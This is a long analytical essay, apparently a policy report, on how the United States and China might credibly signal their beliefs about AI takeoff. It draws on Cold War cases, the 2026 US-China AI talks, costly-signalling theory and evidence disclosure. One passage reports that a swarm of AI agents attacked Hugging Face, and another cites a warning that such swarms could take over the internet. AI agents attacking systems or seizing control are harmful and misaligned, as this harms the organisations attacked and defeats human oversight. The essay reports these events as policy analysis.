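Moscow may have had no single belief, which complicates Casey's evidence. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought the military measures came mainly from instability in the Soviet leadership. According to a CIA memorandum in the same appendix, Andropov may have promised the armed forces more resources in return for their support as he rose to power, and talk of an American threat would have helped him. So unworried leaders might have ordered the same measures. If half of unworried governments in that position would do so, rather than one in ten, the 72 percent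 calculated earlier falls to 34 percent.

### Missile defence from Reykjavik to Washington

In March 1983 Reagan announced a programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Soviet leaders said it would let the United States strike first and then block most of the retaliation. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan accepted limits on SDI. Reagan refused, and later wrote in a directive that the Soviet package focused on "killing" the programme (U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*). In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped the SDI condition for cuts in medium-range missiles, and that December he signed a treaty eliminating them.

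Soviet views of SDI were mixed, although the change could suggest that Moscow had never really feared it. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses the files of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. The files show that political and military leaders were seriously concerned that missile defences could upset the nuclear balance. But a commission led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov thought that even prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry used SDI to win support for its own projects, many of which dated from the 1970s. A spy who obtained one document might have reported alarm, doubt or opportunism, depending on which office it came from.

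Podvig also judges Soviet priorities by what Moscow was willing to trade. When the two countries agreed in late 1984 to resume arms talks, Moscow insisted on discussing space weapons but barely changed its 1983 positions on missiles. If limiting SDI had been its main goal, Podvig argues, it would have offered more. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a state may hold back its best offer even when it badly wants a deal, and Moscow did offer much more at Reykjavik.

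Moscow could drop its condition partly because it found cheaper ways to respond. Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures. The resulting plans included shortening the time a missile's engines burn, which gives defenders less time to hit it, and rotating missiles so that a laser would not heat one spot. Most of the projects used proven technology and were relatively inexpensive. Podvig thinks they gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue arms cuts. A government that abandons a demand may therefore have made it sincerely and later found another way to deal with the danger.

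The timing suggests that politics also mattered. The plans reached the Soviet Defence Council in July 1987, five months after Gorbachev had separated the medium-range missiles from SDI. The National Security Archive (2019) finds that the most powerful argument for separating them came in a memorandum of 25 February by Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser to Gorbachev. That argument did not rest on Soviet security or on any link to SDI. In a Politburo discussion published by the National Security Archive, Gorbachev complained that Washington was playing for time to develop SDI while making Moscow look like the obstacle to an agreement. He thought that separating the issues and cutting 1,000 powerful missiles would make the biggest impression on world opinion. He still opposed SDI, but it no longer served his purposes to make everything depend on it.

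The Soviet space programme shows how actions can lag behind beliefs. In 1985 the government ordered faster work on Skif, an orbital laser weapon project. By February 1987 officials had cancelled the test spacecraft's most weapon-like experiments, apparently because they would have undermined the Soviet negotiating position. The spacecraft still launched in May, although a software error kept it from reaching orbit. An observer who saw only the launch might have concluded that Moscow was committed to space weapons just as its leaders were losing interest in them. Large data centres also take years to plan and build, so a new one may reflect what a government believed when it approved the project rather than what it believes now.

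### Fears that happen to be useful

A strong motive to make a claim can make it nearly useless as evidence, but doesn't show that the claim is false. In 1984 Moscow's talk of war was easy to dismiss because American analysts could list several benefits Moscow would get from it. In the earlier example, if only 20 percent of states without the belief would claim to have it, the claim would raise the analyst's estimate from 30 to 66 percent. If a motive to pretend raised that 20 percent to 70, the estimate would reach only 36 percent. Even if every state without the belief would make the claim, the estimate would fall only to 28 percent, leaving the analyst close to the original 30 percent and reliant on whatever other evidence there is.

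Officials also tend to assume that a rival sees their country as they do. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, found it hard to believe that Moscow feared an American nuclear strike, because he knew the idea was preposterous. Soviet leaders could not know American intentions as he did. Moscow had used military exercises as cover for its 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, and its leaders may have wrongly expected NATO to do the same. An official who is certain that their own government would never use an AI lead to coerce anyone could easily and wrongly conclude that a rival is faking its fear of coercion.

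McFarlane later recalled that Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending, and that the United States should ignore them either way. But in his diary for 18 November 1983, Reagan described Soviet leaders as paranoid about an attack and thought Washington should assure them that nobody there intended one.

A rival's stated fear may deserve a response even if it is probably not real. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wanted analysts to estimate both how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the rival's fear is real, and that ignoring a real fear would do 100 units of harm. Ignoring it would then do 20 units of harm on average, while giving the rival everything it asks for would do 30. If a small reassurance did 2 units of harm but halved the harm from a real fear from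 100 to 50, the average total would be 12.

This method could teach rivals to invent alarming but unlikely fears if governments made large concessions in response to every one. Small reassurances mostly avoid this problem, because a state that is pretending gains little from them. By early 1984, some American officials thought it wise to warn Moscow before future nuclear exercises. Such warnings would have calmed a frightened government without giving a manipulative one what it wanted, which was to keep the new missiles out of Europe.

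## What do Washington and Beijing say they believe, and does their conduct fit?

The United States and China have held talks on AI risks since 2024, but neither has announced negotiations over limits on AI development or a detection standard. The public record therefore shows what each government says it believes and what it does, but not how it would bargain over inspections.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

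The US and Chinese presidents agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to hold a government dialogue on AI, and their officials held the first round in Geneva the following May, according to Fudan University. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the talks drifted into politics and trade. Beijing may have seen the meeting as ordinary diplomacy, or it may have kept its experts at home to avoid revealing information.

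More than two years passed before the next round. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart government talks on AI (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). Officials met that September as part of their regular trade negotiations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). At a summit in Washington later that month, the two leaders set up a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other.

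The two governments published different names for the dialogue. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which listed no agreement about terminology.

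The American name for AI is poor evidence of whether Washington expects takeoff. Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and his officials use it for every kind of AI, including systems already in use.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua's account does not mention this agreement.

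Before the Shenzhen trip, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This is the closest the talks have come to verification, since inspectors would need agreed tests to tell whether a model exceeded a limit. But the exchange would not give either government access to the other's models.

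### What American officials say

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI. Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI, wins" (MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026)). A day later he wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026)).

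The first remark is about whether a lead would be decisive and the second is about whether people could lose control of AI, so the two are consistent. A government that believed both would have a strong reason to race. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a bigger prize and a smaller danger of catastrophe both make breaking an agreement more attractive. A Chinese official who took Trump at his word on both points would expect Washington to be tempted to cheat, and would want strict inspections.

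Trump said nothing in these remarks about how fast takeoff would be, although speed determines how early inspectors must detect a violation. Amodei did give a timescale. In July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, replied, "I don't see what you see in the lab." If Sacks was being candid, he knew less than the companies did about how quickly AI was improving. Washington's beliefs may then depend partly on what companies choose to tell it, and Sacks thought the companies had a commercial motive, since they could face huge liability for a damaging cyberattack.

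American officials were calling for a large technological lead well before these talks. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips, and Washington restricted sales of those chips to China the following month. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. By early 2025, according to ChinaTalk, a member of Trump's cabinet was warning of an "AI arms race".

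This language is much older than the 2026 talks, so Washington probably did not invent it as a bargaining position. But Sullivan's goal does not imply a belief in decisive advantage, since a country can want the largest possible lead for ordinary military or commercial reasons. Trump's "whoever wins AI, wins" comes much closer to expressing that belief.

A leader trying to keep a rival calm would play AI down. Trump did the opposite, which is some evidence that he meant what he said. But he was also arguing with people at home. Stocks slipped on the day of the "hoax" post because investors feared that companies would build fewer data centres, and AI was becoming a political liability for him shortly before congressional elections. The claim that limits would let China win is a useful argument against regulation, whatever the speaker believes about takeoff.

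American officials also describe China's position in ways that are hard to reconcile. In August Trump said the United States was leading "by a lot" (The Morung Express' *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026)), and in November Bessent said China's own chip industry was probably many years behind. Yet Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium, saying China would overtake the United States. These claims could all be right if a moratorium lasted for years or if China could catch up without the best chips. But inspectors have more time to detect cheating by a rival that is far behind, so an American negotiator who demanded very fast detection would have to explain why such a distant competitor was so dangerous.

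### Does Beijing expect general AI?

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that China's leaders are pursuing AGI. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. That August the government issued a plan called AI+, which set goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035 and promoted the use of AI models in science, industry and public services. Local governments had moved earlier. The city of Beijing helped found an institute for general AI in 2020, and its 2023 AI measures included exploring new paths to AGI.

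The translation of Xi's remark added the word "decisive" to describe the opportunity. The remark would be strong evidence if he had used that word himself. The Chinese phrase, 占领先机、赢得优势, means roughly "seize the early opportunity and gain the advantage", and Jamestown Foundation elsewhere translates it as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". Xi was clearly telling officials that acting early brings an advantage, but he did not say that the winner could dominate everyone else.

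ChinaTalk staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic, using evidence from early 2025, and reached the opposite conclusion. The Politburo first mentioned general AI in 2023, but the Chinese term can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". A few months later, an article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* explained it as AI that can do many tasks, unlike specialised systems. When the industry ministry funded work under this heading, it planned data centres with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The ministry also grouped general AI with the metaverse and humanoid robots.

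American export controls partly explain why China has not built larger clusters. But China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024 and scattered them across many small sites, some of them underused. A government that expected AGI soon would probably have gathered more of the chips in one place.

The Jamestown Foundation argues persuasively that Chinese leaders want research breakthroughs, not only useful applications. Its evidence that they believe in AGI is weaker. It says that Xi's 2018 directives presupposed AGI ambitions, though it concedes that he did not use the term, and it treats the AI+ plan's goals for software agents and scientific models as steps towards AGI. A government could adopt all of these goals while expecting only very useful software.

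ChinaTalk's conclusion is older, however, and Beijing may have changed its mind since. The heads of several Chinese companies expect AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it a certainty, but they also have investors and customers to impress. ChinaTalk suggested that it would count as a change if the government or major investors concentrated resources on AGI while speaking differently about it in public.

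Both sides of this debate mostly argue about whether Beijing expects AGI to arrive, rather than whether it thinks a lead would be decisive. A government could expect AGI and still think it will be like electricity, which enriched many countries without giving one of them dominance. China's emphasis on spreading AI throughout its economy fits that view at least as well as it fits a plan for dominance.

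Xi has been clearer about control. At the September summit he said AI's development should be "always under human control" (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)), and he repeated the point in Shenzhen. ChinaTalk's believer argued that nobody would worry about losing control of AI unless they already believed it could become very powerful. But "human control" can also mean that officers must approve a drone strike, or that chatbots must obey the Party's rules. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)), which suggests people using AI badly rather than losing control of it.

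Almost any government would endorse human control of AI. Suppose that 95 percent of governments that fear losing control would endorse it, as would 85 percent of governments that don't have this fear. By the updating rule given earlier, Xi's statement would raise an analyst's estimate that Beijing has this fear only from 30 percent to about 32 percent. Bessent spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command" less than two months after his president had dismissed the fear of an AI takeover as a hoax.

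### Chips

In November 2026 Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, with a licence, but nothing more advanced. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department took steps to tighten the limits on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Allowing H200 sales suggests that the US government is not certain an AI lead would be decisive, but its effort to restrict the use of chips in other countries suggests that it doesn't see AI as an ordinary industry either.

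American policy falls between these extremes, and it may not reflect a single belief. Nvidia profits from sales to China, and Bessent had earlier said that his department and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, differed over chip restrictions. The new restrictions also came amid spying allegations about a woman close to Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November. Beijing called the allegations groundless, but they made it politically harder to be lenient about chips.

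Chinese conduct is puzzling too. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry. But a government that expected takeoff within two years would want every good chip it could get, since a domestic industry that is years behind would mature too late to help. The low orders suggest that Beijing expects a longer competition, or that it fears depending on a supplier who could cut it off.

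But official orders may understate Chinese demand, because companies that can rent chips abroad have less need to buy them. If Washington's new limits on renting take effect and orders stay low, that will be better evidence that Beijing is willing to wait for its own chips.

### Releasing and restricting models

Chinese companies often publish their models for anyone to download and run. Alibaba, for example, wants its Qianwen model to become an open "Android for the AI era", according to the Jamestown Foundation. Companies have a commercial reason to publish, since one that is behind can win users by giving its product away. But publishing a model also gives it to American laboratories, so a government that thought today's models could bring a decisive lead would presumably stop companies from publishing them. Beijing's tolerance of open release shows at most what it thinks of current models,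 and it could still plan to keep a much stronger one secret. If Beijing stopped a Chinese company from publishing its strongest model, that would be better evidence that it valued a lead in AI, although it might also be worried about misuse.

Washington has been stricter with at least one American company. It temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, according to ABC News, and in June 2026 Trump issued an executive order on AI oversight.

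This is surprising conduct for an administration whose president thinks he is the only guardrail AI needs. Trump saw no conflict, and boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. His words and the policy would be consistent if officials fear what hackers or foreign governments might do with a powerful model, but not the model itself. Politics may also have played a part, since the administration had a poor relationship with Anthropic and the Pentagon was trying to label the company a security risk.

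China has also held models back. The search company Baidu had a chatbot ready to demonstrate in March 2023, but it had to wait months for regulators to write rules and grant a licence before it could release the bot to the public. ChinaTalk's sceptic took the delay as evidence that Beijing was not racing. The delay shows that in 2023 the government cared more about controlling what chatbots told Chinese citizens than about releasing them quickly. But requiring a licence for public release need not slow research inside a laboratory, so a government could impose the same delay while racing in private.

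### Suspicions on both sides

Some Americans suspect that limits on AI would mainly help China. Trump said that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres. In a memorandum, the White House accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means training other models on their outputs (Fudan University). Officials who believe this could expect Chinese companies to keep distilling during a pause and catch up while American companies stood still.

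That is a plausible way China might benefit, but it is not evidence that Beijing seeks limits for this purpose. A government with such a plan should be pressing for a cap on training, but the outcomes China published in September contain no such proposal. Distillation is also much more useful for catching up with the leader than for overtaking it, so it threatens the American lead without giving China a decisive one.

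Chinese state media and commentators, in turn, said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI (Asia Times (2026)). Washington did impose new chip restrictions in November, but they may still be wrong about its motive, because it had been restricting chips since 2022, long before it sought these talks.

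Others in Beijing may worry that the talks are a way to extract secrets. Former US officials gave them reason to in July, when they argued that talks on AI safety serve American interests by giving Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They may only have wanted to win over sceptics at home, but Chinese officials can read the article too. Even before any inspector arrives, a government that explains how it tests its models reveals something about what they can do. Washington faces the same problem, and may have more to lose if its models are better.

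The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules for AI. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing it, a foreign ministry spokesman said in September (Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Each position serves the country that holds it, so each government can attribute the other's to self-interest. China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mostly developing ones that could support it at the UN, while global rules would probably constrain the leading country most.

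In 1987 Moscow tested American sincerity about chemical weapons by accepting the inspections Washington had demanded. Neither Washington nor Beijing can test the other this way on AI yet, because neither has publicly proposed a limit for the other to accept.

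## Which costly actions make a stated belief credible?

When a rival does not believe a government's claim about AI, the government can support the claim with a costly signal, an action by which it would lose too much if the claim were false. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that the signal has to be costly only to a dishonest sender, so an honest one may lose little or nothing by sending it.

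Suppose a state says an AI lead would be decisive, and offers to open its own data centres to inspectors before anyone else does. Opening them means a loss of 8 units. If its rival believes the claim, the two will sign a strict treaty. A state that really fears a decisive lead values that treaty at 12, so it gains 4 by making the offer. A state that is pretending values the treaty at only 5, so it would lose 3 by making the offer and does not make it. The offer is convincing if the loss from opening the data centres is between 5 and 12, because below 5 both kinds of state would make it and above 12 neither would. But if the pretender also hoped to copy methods worth 6 from its rival's laboratories, the treaty would be worth 11 to it. It would then gain 3 by making the offer, so the offer would no longer show whether the state believed its claim.

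An action can also be convincing because a state with one belief expects to lose more from it than a state with another. To use invented figures again, suppose that selling advanced chips to a rival earns 5 units but does 50 units of harm if an AI lead turns out to be decisive. A state that thinks this is 2 percent likely expects 1 unit of harm and a net gain of 4, while a state that privately thinks it is 30 percent likely expects 15 units of harm and a net loss of 10. Selling the chips therefore supports a claim that AI is an ordinary technology, unless the second state would gain more than 10 from being thought a sceptic.

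### Four ways to pay

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts costly signals into four kinds, based on when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on the sender's later actions. A 2023 brief by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, applies this classification to AI.

A state ties its hands when it takes an action that will hurt it only if it later backs down. For example, a government that publicly promises to test powerful AI models would be embarrassed if it skipped the tests. Sunk costs are those the state pays at once and cannot recover, such as the cost of building test facilities. Instalment costs fall due over time whatever the state does, as when it commits to tracking the chips in its data centres for years.

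Reducible costs are costs that a state pays now but can at least partly recover if it does what it said it would. Quek's example is a government that threatens war and builds bomb shelters, which are expensive in peacetime but reduce its losses if it fights. CSET's examples include investment in AI models whose workings people can understand. For a belief about takeoff, the closest equivalent is a precaution that is worthwhile only if the belief is true. A government that says AI will soon be decisive could spend heavily on protecting its power grid and banks from AI-driven attacks, whereas a government that doubted this would expect most of that money to be wasted.

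Precautions of this kind have influenced rivals before. In October 1962, just before Khrushchev proposed a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received two other alarming reports at about the same time, so the effect of the hospital report is hard to judge.

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. Building a nuclear base abroad is a sunk cost, but maintaining it is an instalment cost, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year for a NATO base in Europe. Pure sunk costs seem to be rare. Altman and Quek (2024) found almost no clear-cut cases among the examples in the mainstream literature. They think states usually prefer to incur some of the costs of a conflict in advance, or to shift the military balance in their favour.

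### Quek's experiments

In December 2017 Quek ran four online experiments, one for each kind of cost, with a total of 1,707 American adults. Participants read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. They also read that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

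| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more believable only when it was reducible, meaning that X could recover it by carrying out the threat. For the other three kinds, a small cost was no more convincing than none. This may be because, as Fearon had suggested, a half-hearted signal implies that the sender is unwilling to send a stronger one. A high cost clearly raised credibility for sunk and reducible costs, and raised it more modestly for tied hands. For instalments, the difference between a high cost and no cost could have been chance.

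The wording of the experiments probably affected these results. A cost of zero should mean the same thing in every experiment, but the ratings at zero ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is larger than the effect of a high cost in every experiment except the one on reducible costs. At a cost of 10, reducible costs were rated almost the same as tied hands, so their apparent advantage comes mostly from a lower rating at zero.

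The results may not carry over to AI, because participants judged whether a country would carry out a threat, not whether it believed what it said. If they do, a government that opened one minor data centre to support a claim that AI is decisive might persuade nobody. The audience also matters. In survey experiments about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019, *The Price of Peace*) found that costly signals did most to persuade the people who needed reassurance least.

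### A state that expects to win

A decisive advantage poses a problem for costly signals, because the state that gains it may no longer care about the penalty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could show that it would not use such an advantage to threaten other countries' survival. The paper adapts Fearon's signalling games to a state that will soon gain the advantage and a rival that must decide whether to attack first. The rival does not know whether the leading state is restrained and would gain nothing by abusing its advantage, or is aggressive and would gain a lot.

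Suppose an early war would set each side back by 10, and abuse would gain an aggressive leader 50 and harm the rival by 100. A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to be trusted, because trust would spare it the war. An aggressive leader would accept up to 60, because trust would spare it the war and also let it abuse its advantage. It can therefore match any sunk cost that a restrained leader would accept. Patell and Guest prove that, in their games, the rival can never tell the two apart by either sunk costs or instalment costs.

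Tying hands works differently, by removing the leader's incentive to abuse its advantage. If abuse would trigger a penalty of at least 50, even an aggressive leader does best by leaving its advantage unused, so the rival has no reason to attack. A deposit of 50 that the leader loses only if it abuses its advantage has the same effect. Either way, the rival is safe without learning which kind of leader it faces. It learns this only in a variant of the model where an aggressive leader fears others catching up so much that it would rather fight early than leave its advantage unused. If the penalty is large enough, such a leader refuses to bind itself, and its refusal shows the rival that it is aggressive.

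A big enough penalty is hard to find, because voters and other countries may fail to punish a broken promise, as they may a lie. A sum of money that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made far richer. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many American chips in a country that the United States has little control over. American users could run them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. An aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to attack the host and its original target at the same time.

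A restrained leader could also turn aggressive once it gains the advantage. The rival should hold back only if the chance of this is no more than the harm from an early war divided by the harm from suffering abuse, which is 10 percent in the example. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about real rivals, who may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States will get one. A rival that sees only an even chance of the United States getting one can tolerate a 20 percent chance of abuse if it does. A combination of weak measures might then be enough, such as giving Congress more say over first strikes and training AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty.

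### From intentions to beliefs

*Demonstrating Restraint* is about what a state intends to do with an advantage, whereas a dispute over inspections may depend on whether the state expects one. Its result on sunk costs also applies to claims that AI is ordinary. A state that secretly expects AI to be decisive and plans to cheat gains more from light inspection than an honest sceptic does. In the earlier example, with a 40 percent chance of detection, cheating was worth about 12 to a state that thought a decisive lead was 30 percent likely. A state that thought a decisive lead was 2 percent likely would lose about 4, so it would not cheat. The secret believer is therefore willing to spend more than the sceptic on any signal that is equally costly for both.

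The result applies less neatly to claims that AI is decisive. A state that really fears being cheated will often value strict inspection more than a state that only wants access or compensation, so other states can use a sunk cost to tell the two apart, as in the example at the start of this section. If so, a state can prove that it is alarmed more easily than it can prove that it is calm. Yoder reaches a similar conclusion about states' goals, finding that states have more trouble showing friendly intentions than a willingness to fight. One reason is that reassuring gestures often leave even an honest state more vulnerable.

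Long-term commitments are especially poor evidence that a state thinks AI is ordinary. A state that does think so, and promises to pay 1 unit a year for 20 years, expects to pay 20 units. A state that expects to dominate its rivals after two years expects to pay only 2 units under the same promise, so it is more willing to sign.

Beliefs about AI may also change faster than intentions do, because one new model could turn a sceptic into a believer within weeks. A single costly action would not reveal such a change. But if a government can stop paying an instalment cost, each payment is some evidence that it still holds the belief, and a missed payment is a warning that it may not. Quek's experiments could not measure this advantage because they collected only one rating of one threat.

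Signals about intentions can also reveal beliefs. Patell and Guest suggest that Washington could let more members of Congress oversee secret weapons programmes derived from AI, but warn that rivals might conclude that such weapons are coming. A government has little reason to promise not to abuse an advantage it never expects to have. One that wants to play down AI will therefore avoid such promises, and a rival that receives one learns something about the government's beliefs about takeoff as well as its intentions.

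A deposit can also make it less important to know what a state believes. In the earlier example, a state lost 20 if inspectors caught it cheating. Suppose it also kept chips worth 30 in a neutral country, which would seize them if it was caught. This would lower the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 63 to 40 percent for a state that thinks a decisive lead is 30 percent likely, and from 82 to 64 percent for one that thinks it is 90 percent likely. Inspections just strict enough to deter the first state without a deposit would then almost deter the second with one. The deposit is also safer here than in Patell and Guest's game because the host would seize the chips when inspectors caught the violation, before the cheater had won, though the host would still have to be willing to punish a great power.

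### Backing a claim that AI is decisive

Even a costly action is weak evidence if the state had another reason to take it. Yoder calls this problem "issue ambiguity" and gives the example of China's push for control in the South China Sea, which could be about natural resources, military power, shipping or national identity. Americans care much more about some of these than others, and China has a reason to attribute its behaviour to whichever worries them least.

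Apart from sincere belief, the most likely reason for a state to volunteer for intrusive inspection is to gain access to its rival's laboratories. Some states also have less to lose by making the offer. Under the payoffs used earlier, an 80 percent chance of detection imposes an exposure cost of 16 on state A and 32 on state B, so the offer would be much more convincing from B. A rival could test the motive by proposing neutral inspectors who report only whether each side complies. A state that fears cheating should still be interested, but one that hopes to copy its rival's methods should lose interest. The test would not expose a state that had already moved its most important work to a hidden site.

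A government might also slow its own AI development and give up the revenue. This is good evidence that it is worried about something, but it may be worried about losing control of AI rather than about a rival's lead. A government that expected AI to give the leader a decisive advantage, and was confident of controlling the AI, would be reluctant to slow down alone because its rival might take the lead. Slowing down supports a government's claim that AI is decisive much better if it does so in exchange for verified limits on the rival. The government might also be presenting a slowdown forced by a shortage of chips or electricity as a choice, or responding to voters who dislike data centres. Outsiders should therefore ask whether it could have gone faster, and how much it would have earned.

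### Backing a claim that AI is ordinary

Selling advanced chips to a rival is a promising signal that a government doubts takeoff, because a government that expected takeoff would lose more by selling them. But a government may also allow the sales because chipmakers, who profit from them, press for permission to export. It may also want to keep its rival dependent on foreign chips so that it can cut off the supply later.

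The quality of the chips matters too. If second-tier chips would do only 15 units of harm rather than 50, a state that thought a decisive lead was 30 percent likely would expect to lose 4.5 by selling them, so it could sell them for 5 and still gain. Sales like those that Washington allowed in 2026 are therefore compatible with quite a strong belief that AI could be decisive. Selling the best chips in large numbers would be much harder to explain unless the government seriously doubted this, though it could still revoke the licences if it changed its mind.

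Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model, nobody can recall it. In that respect, letting companies publish weights is a stronger signal that a government doesn't expect takeoff than letting them sell chips. But the developer may only want to win users, as in China, and a government that does expect takeoff loses little when a company releases last year's model. It would lose much more by allowing the release of the country's strongest model, though it could still expect a later one to be decisive.

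### When companies send the signals

Most of these actions depend partly on companies, which may not share their government's beliefs. The CSET brief warned in 2023 that AI companies' interests may conflict with those of their home countries, and that companies may think about costs differently. It also found that one action by a company can make another less convincing. Researchers received OpenAI's detailed account of GPT-4's risks well, but the account did less to convince a wider audience that the company cared about safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. The brief contrasted this with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. It classed that delay as an instalment cost.

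Anthropic again held back a broad release with Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind its April 2026 warning about software weaknesses. It published a 244-page report on the model but gave access only to selected partners so that defenders could prepare, according to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland. Forgoing sales from a broad release is some evidence that Anthropic believed the danger was real. But the announcement also served as advertising, and believing that AI can help hackers is much narrower than believing in takeoff.

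Foreign governments may still treat such decisions as official policy. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose program beat the best human players at Go, as an extension of American state power. So a company that publishes its best model could make its government look sceptical about takeoff, and one that races ahead could make its government's promise of restraint less credible.

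CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* recommends combining public and private messages, which can make both more credible. A government that orders its companies to slow down may bear little of the cost itself, because most of the lost revenue is theirs. If the government compensated them out of its own budget, its rival would have more reason to think the government believed what it said.

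## Can disclosed evidence stand in for a stated belief?

A government may make a sacrifice for several reasons, so it might do better to show its rival the evidence behind its belief. Verifiable disclosure means showing evidence that a state may withhold but cannot fake, such as a laboratory's records of how fast its models are improving. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that people who hold such evidence can choose to reveal it even when they don't have to. Both wrote about sellers who know the quality of their goods, so applying the argument to AI is an inference.

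### Why silence can give a state away

Suppose a state wants light inspections, so it wants its rival to think that a covert lead is unlikely to be decisive. The state has research results that would lead anyone who saw them to put the probability of a covert lead being decisive at 10, 60 or 80 percent. The rival knows the results exist and thinks the three figures are equally likely.

If the state never published its results, the rival would use the average, 50 percent. A state whose results point to 10 percent therefore gains by publishing them. Once the rival expects this, it infers that a silent state is at 60 or 80 percent and raises its estimate to 70. A state at 60 percent now gains by publishing too. Only a state at 80 percent is left, and it gains nothing by staying silent because the rival has worked out its result. Economists call this process unravelling.

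If a state wants strict inspections, the order of disclosure is reversed. The state at 80 percent publishes first, and the rival eventually takes silence to mean 10 percent. A known motive to mislead makes cheap talk less informative, but it helps when states disclose evidence because the rival can infer which results the state would want to hide.

### When silence stays ambiguous

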